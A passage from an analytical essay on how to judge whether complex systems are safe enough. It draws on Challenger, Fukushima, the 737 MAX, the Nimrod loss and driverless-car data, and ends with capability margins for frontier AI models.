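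Once an estimate is this low, a developer gains more from having someone check the analysis than from lowering the number further. If better equipment cut the official figure to 1 in 10 million, the total would fall only from 11 to about 10 in a million, while halving the chance of a serious flaw would cut it to 6 in a million.

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also distinguish three places where a flaw can occur:

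- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.
- **The model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out the contribution of one type of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

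Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

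Other researchers later found a flaw in the physicists' argument. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if they had. By then, the collider had already run for five years on the basis of that argument. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument does not always mean that the system is dangerous.

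The problem is clearest with the most extreme estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied whether a collider could create dangerous black holes spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The analysis is so much more likely than that to contain a mistake that the figure is useless as an estimate of the actual risk. Reactor estimates can have a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese operators put the risk from specific hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis as low as 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year. If there is a 1% chance that such an estimate is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in a million, or 10,000 times the estimate.

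One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true of ordinary risks, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* with decisions about AI. It adds that the pencil objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

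A harder problem is that nobody knows what value to give P(X | not A). A system can be perfectly safe even if its assessment contains a serious mistake, and a reviewer who picks 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 gets a very different answer. The formula is therefore better for testing a claim than for producing a new estimate. If the limit is 1 in a million and there is a 1% chance that the developer's main argument is flawed, the developer has to explain why the risk would still be below 1 in 10,000 if that argument failed.

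A second, independent argument is the best way to provide that explanation. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments fail only 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. As with physical barriers, two arguments that use the same doubtful data are not independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, having a team argue that the system is dangerous, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common failures.

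### *Challenger*: measuring the wrong margin

*Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each such joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

NASA's own criterion was sound. With a few exceptions, it required each of the shuttle's systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the shuttle could lose one component and still end the mission safely. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains how NASA came to fly without meeting it. Tests in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open, which could leave the backup seal too loose to work. NASA's managers accepted this in 1982 and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, a week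 before the next launch, NASA waived the requirement for a backup without following its usual procedure for such changes.

Managers still believed that the backup would work except in rare cases. Their analysis covered the joint's dimensions but not the effect of cold, which makes rubber slower to spring back into shape. The joint was at 31°F (about -1°C) for *Challenger*'s last launch, 22°F colder than on any earlier flight. The mistake was harder to notice because, as the Presidential Commission found, most problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup. One database did so more than five weeks after the accident.

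Officials also misused the idea of a safety margin. On a flight a year earlier, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that the designers had intended the seals not to erode at all. If a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because it has already failed to perform as designed. A useful margin would have measured how far the launch conditions, including the temperature, were from those in which the seals stopped working.

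Even if its reasoning was accepted, the claim depended on predicting the erosion correctly. Engineers expected the seals in another type of joint to lose at most 0.070 inches on a 1985 flight, but one seal lost 0.171 inches.

NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Managers had no comparable evidence for their figure. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident could not show which estimate was right, because even if the true risk had been 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed.

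Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its criterion for the main engines. The original rule limited an engine to half the time that two sample engines had each run without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA let engines run for roughly as long as it had taken the first cracks to appear. It then argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

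The fail-safe rule would have grounded the shuttle until engineers fixed the joint. The rule failed because NASA could waive it without an independent decision. Anyone who relies on a multi-part test therefore needs to know how many of its conditions have been waived for the operator.

### Fukushima Daiichi: layers that flooded together

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as planned. A tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant less than an hour later. It flooded most of the generators, the electrical panels that distributed their power and the seawater cooling pumps, and three reactor cores melted.

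The plant had several safety systems for each reactor, but many of them stood low on the same stretch of coast. Mapping the generators and their heights above sea level would have shown an analyst that one wave could disable them, whereas counting them would have shown only plenty of redundancy.

Japan's criterion at the time was mostly a set of fixed rules. The plant had to withstand certain accidents and natural hazards, and its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had most recently assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres. Under the national design guide, reviewers did not have to consider a long loss of all mains and generator power, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired. This reasoning relied on one layer of protection recovering before the plant needed the next.

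In 2008 the company's own calculations suggested that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but it delayed new defences while it sought further study. Zheng and colleagues blame a "safety myth", the belief that a plant is safe if it complies with the rules. They also blame Japan's reluctance to require probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which left the plant dependent on assumptions that did not allow for rare but extreme natural hazards.

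A PRA might have exposed the weakness, but only if it included tsunamis and realistically estimated the chance of a very large one. The CDF used to check a limit could also have understated the danger, because analysts calculate it for one reactor at a time, so it is the same whether reactors fail separately or together. Suppose a site has three reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year. If the causes are separate, the site has an accident at a single reactor about once in 33,000 years. If a tsunami is the only cause, all three melt together once in 100,000 years, and the staff have to deal with three accidents on a flooded site.

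In the United States, an NRC task force set up after the accident recommended keeping defence in depth as the main principle of reactor safety, with more and better layers of protection. Nourbakhsh explains that it also wanted explicit requirements for accidents more severe than those a plant is designed to withstand.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rated too low

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

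The aircraft rule forbids designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but MCAS took its reading from only one sensor at a time. The rule did not prevent this because Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A major failure condition is allowed to result from a single fault and to occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one.

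Boeing based the "major" rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the aircraft's tail surface move as MCAS would. The tests did not simulate the sensor failure, which in the real accidents also set off several other warnings and made it harder for the crews to work out what was wrong. During development, Boeing had also increased the maximum tail surface movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the same rating.

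The most demanding part of the test therefore depended on an earlier judgement about human behaviour. A reviewer could have checked the rating by asking what would happen if the pilots did nothing for ten seconds, or if MCAS activated several times in a row. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors and stay inactive if they disagreed.

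Any system of graded requirements gives developers a strong incentive to put a hazard in a lower category, because doing so saves far more work than making a small improvement to the design. The person who assigns the category should therefore not be someone who benefits from a lower rating.

### Nimrod: a safety case completed on paper

A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

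The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before the accident. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, such a case is meant to show that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Both conditions depend heavily on judgement, and they cover only the risks that someone has identified and assessed.

Officials accepted the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft during a slide presentation, although much of its hazard analysis was unfinished. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the open hazards included the one that destroyed the aircraft. Counting the unfinished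 entries would have given the officials grounds to refuse the case.

The hazard that mattered also received too low a rating. According to a report posted in the aviation forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team responsible for the aircraft, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He admitted that it should have received a higher grade and further action.

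The people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Earlier shuttle flights had reassured NASA's managers in the same way. A long record is some evidence of safety, but the Nimrod was ageing and flying more demanding missions, so its record from earlier decades was weak evidence of its condition in 2006.

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. For example, consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write documents too long for anyone to use, giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors check whether the developer followed the process but never ask whether the argument is right. He found that hardly anyone who flew or maintained the Nimrod had heard of its safety case. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints, including that auditors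 followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

He still regards safety cases as invaluable. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also proposed giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. Their involvement seems more important than the new name, because they are the most likely to know about leaks and improvised repairs that are never recorded in the design documents.

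### Whether defence in depth needs a number

Three of the four accidents involved rules or qualitative judgements that people applied badly, which supports the case for measuring risk. George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, defended quantification in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He accepted that risk assessments deal poorly with human behaviour during accidents, software failures, design errors and an organisation's attitude to safety. But he argued that traditional rules have the same weaknesses, and that a risk assessment at least covers thousands of accident sequences and lets critics examine its assumptions. He wanted the results to inform decisions without being the only basis for them.

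Traditional reactor rules, as Nourbakhsh describes them, require analysis of a fixed list of accidents and assume a single failure in the active safety systems, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) also covers combinations of failures. The first full PRA, published in the United States in 1975, found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to risk than the huge pipe break regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with an ordinary disturbance and a stuck valve, and the operators made it worse by misreading what was happening.

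*Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to the objection that the numbers are too uncertain to use by arguing that people who manage risk often have only rough and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and cannot avoid using them when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good argument for making estimates, but it does not show that a system should pass or fail on the estimate alone.

Engineers who accept the need for both numbers and layers still disagree about why the layers are there. Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues described two positions in *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999):

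- On the *structuralist* view, defence in depth is a principle in its own right. Designers ask of each barrier what would happen if it failed, and provide another barrier, however reliable the existing one appears to be.
- On the *rationalist* view, defence in depth compensates for uncertainty. Analysts estimate the risk and how uncertain it is, and designers add layers where the uncertainty makes them worthwhile.

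The structuralist view gives no clear point at which to stop adding barriers, since a designer can always ask what would happen if the newest one failed too. The NRC's advisory committee raised this concern in a 1999 letter that Nourbakhsh quotes. The committee wanted limits on defence in depth that depended on how uncertain the risk estimate is, so that unnecessary layers would not cancel the benefits of better analysis. The rationalist view has the opposite weakness, since it can justify removing a layer because analysts feel certain, as NASA's managers did about the shuttle.

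For the plants with one and two barriers, the disagreement depends on how likely a barrier is to be worthless. If the chance is 1%, and the doubts about the two barriers are independent, the second barrier cuts the risk from 11 to 1.7 in a million. If the chance is only 1 in a million, the two designs are almost equally safe, and the second barrier is a waste of money. A rationalist has to estimate that chance, which is hardest to do for a new technology, while a structuralist requires the second barrier anyway and accepts that it will sometimes be unnecessary.

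Sorensen and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the main layers are compulsory and risk analysis determines how much protection each must provide. Nourbakhsh would let the balance depend on the uncertainty and the stakes, relying on quantitative analysis where both are low and on traditional defence in depth where both are high. His approach makes sense, but someone still has to judge how uncertain the analysis is, and the developer has an interest in saying the uncertainty is low.

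### Failures and the checks that reveal them

| Type of failure | Test that can miss it | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts leave out a cause | Single-metric; also multi-part if the fixed list of accidents leaves it out | Have a separate team search for hazards, including at the site and in old accident records |
| Safety depends on one barrier | Single-metric | Recalculate the risk with each barrier removed in turn |
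| An acceptable mean conceals a severe possibility | Single-metric | Report the upper percentiles and the result if each main assumption is wrong |
| A reduction in one risk offsets an increase in another | Single-metric | Show the change for each hazard and each group of people |
| Analysts split one risk into many small ones | Single-metric, if the limit applies to each sequence | Add up all the sequences |
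| The metric does not track the harm | Either | Look for ways in which the harm could happen while the metric stays low |
| The risk analysis contains a serious mistake | Single-metric | Have someone else repeat it, and compare its predictions with minor failures |
| Several layers share a cause of failure | Multi-part, if reviewers only count layers | Map what the layers share, such as location, power and suppliers, and test them together |
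| The margin concerns the wrong variable | Multi-part | Find out which conditions cause failure and test close to them |
| A hazard receives too low a rating | Multi-part, because the strict rule does not apply | Rate the hazard again on the assumption that nobody intervenes in time |
| The operator obtains a waiver or redefines failure | Multi-part | Keep a public list of waivers and changed definitions, each with independent approval |
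| The case meets vague conditions on paper | Multi-part | Count the unresolved hazards, inspect the system and question the people who use it |

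## Driverless cars: both kinds of test applied to AI in service

Driverless cars show more about how these tests work in practice than any other AI system. Like other AI systems, they use software that companies train on data and update often, but the harm they do is much easier to count. Police and insurers already record crashes, human drivers provide a baseline, and the largest fleet has driven far enough to give precise estimates of at least some risks. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

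Waymo has also published the criteria it uses to approve new software, so one can apply both a single-metric test and a multi-part test to the same cars.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The usual single-metric test for driverless cars is a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines this as a lower risk of injury and death than in a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Before deployment, analysts can estimate the risk much as they do for a reactor, using traffic situations instead of accident sequences. After deployment, they can count crashes.

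Waymo compares its number of crashes with estimates of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below come from a standard calculation using Waymo's counts. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the estimates for human drivers.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
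|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The estimate has been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. A second peer-reviewed comparison, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

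The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal reports for the driverless cars and state police databases for human drivers. According to the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles.

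The two comparisons give different results for San Francisco. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while IIHS finds only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, well below its figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles. The measures are different, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the low figure. Both comparisons show that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes, but if a regulator required a 50% reduction in every city, Waymo would pass on its own figures and fail on IIHS's.

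These results apply to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snow. The comparison also combines every version of the software, which can hide a dangerous update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo could expect about 13 instead of 7 in the next 10 million miles, but its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for each major release, even though they would be less precise.

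### Why the data do not yet cover deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

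Waymo's paid passenger service has driven 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million needed for the zero-failure test, but the company says it still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately. At the 2016 rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80% lower, there would be a 45% chance of at least one death by 275 million miles, and the fleet would then fail the test. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death caused by a speeding driver who hits one of its cars could make the fleet fail the test.

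The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once its cars have driven enough miles.

The figures for serious injuries give some reason to expect fewer deaths, as does a simulation in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulation covers only the ways human drivers kill people, and a software fault could cause deaths in ways that human drivers rarely do.

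### Which human drivers to compare

Waymo's baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating how the cars affect road safety today, but Streetsblog USA says human driving sets the bar "way too low".

Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the injury crashes. The remaining drivers then have two-thirds of the average crash rate, so a fleet whose rate is 82% below the average for all drivers is 73% below theirs. The cars still pass comfortably. The objection would matter much more for a fleet only 20% safer than average, because its crash rate would be 20% higher than that of the remaining drivers.

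Correcting for unreported crashes matters about as much. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

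An analyst can also get the wrong answer by comparing different units. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. If the analyst uses crashes per mile instead, a fleet that is as safe as human drivers appears to crash almost 1.8 times as often.

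### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by applying twelve criteria to each combination of software, vehicle and operating area, rather than by using its crash record. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe these criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They argue that averages and behaviour in individual situations both matter, and that the company cannot yet combine all the risks into one number.

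The criteria apply to three layers of the service. The architectural layer covers the vehicle, sensors and computers, and the behavioural layer covers driving. The operational layer includes dealings with passengers, remote assistance and maintenance.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | All |
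| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Architectural |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement | All |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' dangerous actions, compared with a reference driver | Behavioural |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Behavioural |
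| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need recovery | Behavioural |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations | Behavioural |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause severe injury, and how often staff discover new ones | Behavioural |
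| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether staff have dealt with it | Architectural, behavioural |
| Risk management | Deadlines for resolving any individual risk that remains above "very low" | All |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option of suspending it | All |

The fifth criterion, predicted collision risk, is close to the single-metric test. The other criteria can reveal problems that an average can hide, such as a car that often blocks ambulances or repeatedly breaks one traffic rule. Several concern the company's own work, including whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis. The list has no separate requirement for safety margin or independent layers of protection, although the system safety analysis could cover both.

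In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The cars do not have to beat this model in every test, because Waymo sets minimum scores for groups of similar situations.

### Who decides when the criteria conflict

Each criterion has an owner inside the company, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board approves the targets before each review begins and makes the final decision.

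The Board can approve a release but cap the fleet's mileage, exclude conditions such as dense fog, or introduce the software in one city before another. These restrictions limit the harm from a mistake and provide data for the next decision. AI developers could get the same benefits by releasing a model in stages.

If a release does well on predicted collisions but badly on traffic rules, the Board uses its judgement because no fixed rule determines the outcome. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion takes priority over the others and that none formally blocks approval, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Waymo's process is therefore less strict than the NRC's test for reactors, in which a change must meet all five principles.

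*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes that the assessor first check whether the car has broken any fixed requirement. If it has, it fails. Only a car that passes goes on to the risk-based tests. Fixed requirements keep a car that behaves dangerously from passing because of a good average, but a trivial violation can also block a release that would prevent many injuries. The requirements therefore have to be chosen carefully.

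Waymo's paper gives no numerical targets and leaves industry and regulators to agree on minimum standards. An outsider can therefore check that Waymo considers traffic violations, but not how many it accepts. People who did not develop the approval process write the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. They all work for Waymo, which earns money from the release, so this is a weaker check than review by a regulator.

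### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen set out the main objection to the single-metric test in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). They argue that a fleet can cause less harm overall than human drivers and still be unacceptable, for at least three reasons.

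**It may shift risk to vulnerable people.** Total road deaths can fall while pedestrian deaths rise, just as the factory's new maintenance schedule in the earlier example reduced total deaths but put its workers at greater risk. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so there is no sign of such a shift for pedestrians as a whole. But smaller groups, such as children getting off school buses, may not appear in the figures.

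**A car that is safer than average may still drive negligently.** A court does not excuse a driver for running a red light just because they have had fewer crashes than average. Koopman and Widen want companies to owe other road users the same care that a human driver owes, on each occasion. A good average would then not excuse a company whose car injured someone by ignoring an obvious danger.

A driverless fleet may repeat a known defect, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake. One human driver's mistake is weak evidence of how other people will drive. The company can also correct all its cars together, so it has less excuse for letting the mistake continue.

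The main reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If Waymo's estimates are right, each million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes, so a long delay for a minor defect would be hard to justify.

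The reply is less convincing when a company can deal with a defect without withdrawing the fleet. It could keep the cars away from one type of road, or off the roads at certain times, while engineers work on a fix. This still does harm if more dangerous drivers take over those journeys, but much less than stopping the service altogether. The defence of early deployment also depends on knowing that the cars are safer on average than human drivers, which is well supported for injuries but not yet for deaths.

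### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. The department found the cars unsafe for the public and said the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

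Nobody could have judged Cruise's safety by deaths at the time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) has data on only about 750,000 of Cruise's driverless miles in San Francisco. Average American drivers would cause about 0.008 deaths over that distance.

A larger record might not have exposed the fault. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in a crash with serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles. Cruise's cars could therefore have had this fault and still had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

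The method of counting crashes can also hide what the car did. Waymo's comparison records the worst injury in the whole crash sequence. If the first impact seriously injures someone, the total is the same whether the car then stops or drags the person along the road.

A multi-part test could have caught the fault by requiring a car to stay still after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath. Waymo's criterion for severe situations could include such a requirement, but only if somebody thought of the situation first. The test therefore depends on the list of hazards, as a reactor assessment does.

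Neither kind of test works if the company withholds evidence. A regulator can partly guard against this by requiring the company to hand over raw video and vehicle logs within a fixed time after any serious collision.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such a bus. In one, the car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

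*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA found most of the violations it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

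A test based on injuries would hardly detect the problem. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that none of the incidents known by January involved a collision. If the fleet illegally passed 100 buses a year and hit a child in 1 of every 1,000 passes, it would injure one child every ten years on average, far too few to affect a comparison based on 183 injury crashes.

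Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, which may be true. On 12 January, six vehicles including a Waymo passed the same stopped bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). But if human drivers often break the rule against passing stopped school buses, outperforming them is a weak standard for protecting children.

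Waymo's criteria cover traffic violations, unresolved risks and monitoring in service, so applying them should have revealed the problem. An outsider who doesn't know the targets cannot tell whether the software met a lenient standard or failed a strict one and was approved anyway.

The remote assistant, a second layer of protection, also failed in the January incident. The car stopped for the bus and prompted the assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Changing the car's software alone would not prevent that mistake. Waymo could require a second person to confirm the answer before a car passes a stopped school bus, but this would give limited protection if both people saw the same unclear picture.

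Checking this kind of fix takes far less driving than measuring deaths. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the true number is 3,000, the company could show in ten weeks without a violation that its cars fail fewer than 1 time in 10,000. Citations alone would not be enough, because they cover only reported violations and a period without them may include school holidays. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, but the company would have to review every encounter.

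The district asked Waymo not to operate while students were travelling to and from school, and repeated the request in January. By Waymo's figures, Austin would have about 2.7 more injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of by its cars. A regulator who looks only at injuries might therefore refuse the restriction, but one who gives special weight to children, or to a defect that the company says it has fixed, could reasonably impose it until there is good evidence that the cars stop.

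A separate collision shows how the choice of comparison can favour the car. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison starts from the car's speed of 17, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly past children and double-parked cars, so NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to drive near schools.

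### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical limit. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another method to show that the risk is reasonable. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the limit equals one death per 250 million miles. To show by driving alone that it meets this limit, a fleet would need to drive 750 million miles without a death, almost three times Waymo's total.

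The United Nations' Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. It criticises them for not making clear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics. The UN body responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, which would require manufacturers to submit a safety case.

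Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. That standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Waymo's baseline, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. The government says it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

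American federal law does not require a company to prove that a driverless car is safe before putting it on the road, although states such as California require permits. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It does not have to show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, so it can act on the school-bus violations even if Waymo's cars are as safe on average as the company says.

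## Measuring safety margin and layered defences in frontier AI

Regulators can judge driverless cars largely by counting crashes, but frontier AI has no comparable record for the harms people fear most. Decision-makers therefore have to rely more on safety margin and defence in depth, the other parts of a multi-part test. Reactor engineers can measure margin in degrees and list the barriers between the fuel and the public, and AI developers need measurable equivalents.

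### Three margins a developer can measure

The **capability margin** is the gap between what a model can do and the level of ability the developer judges dangerous. The developer should measure it from the model's best-elicited capability, which is the best performance skilled testers can get with good prompts, tools and extra training.

In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that an agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The developer's testers find that it can complete 12-hour tasks, but an outside team with more time gets it to complete 18-hour tasks. The elicitation gap, the difference between what ordinary testing finds and what a determined user could get from the model, is therefore at least a factor of 1.5. The safety margin is at most a factor of 2.2 (40 divided by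 18), compared with 3.3 when calculated from the developer's own tests.

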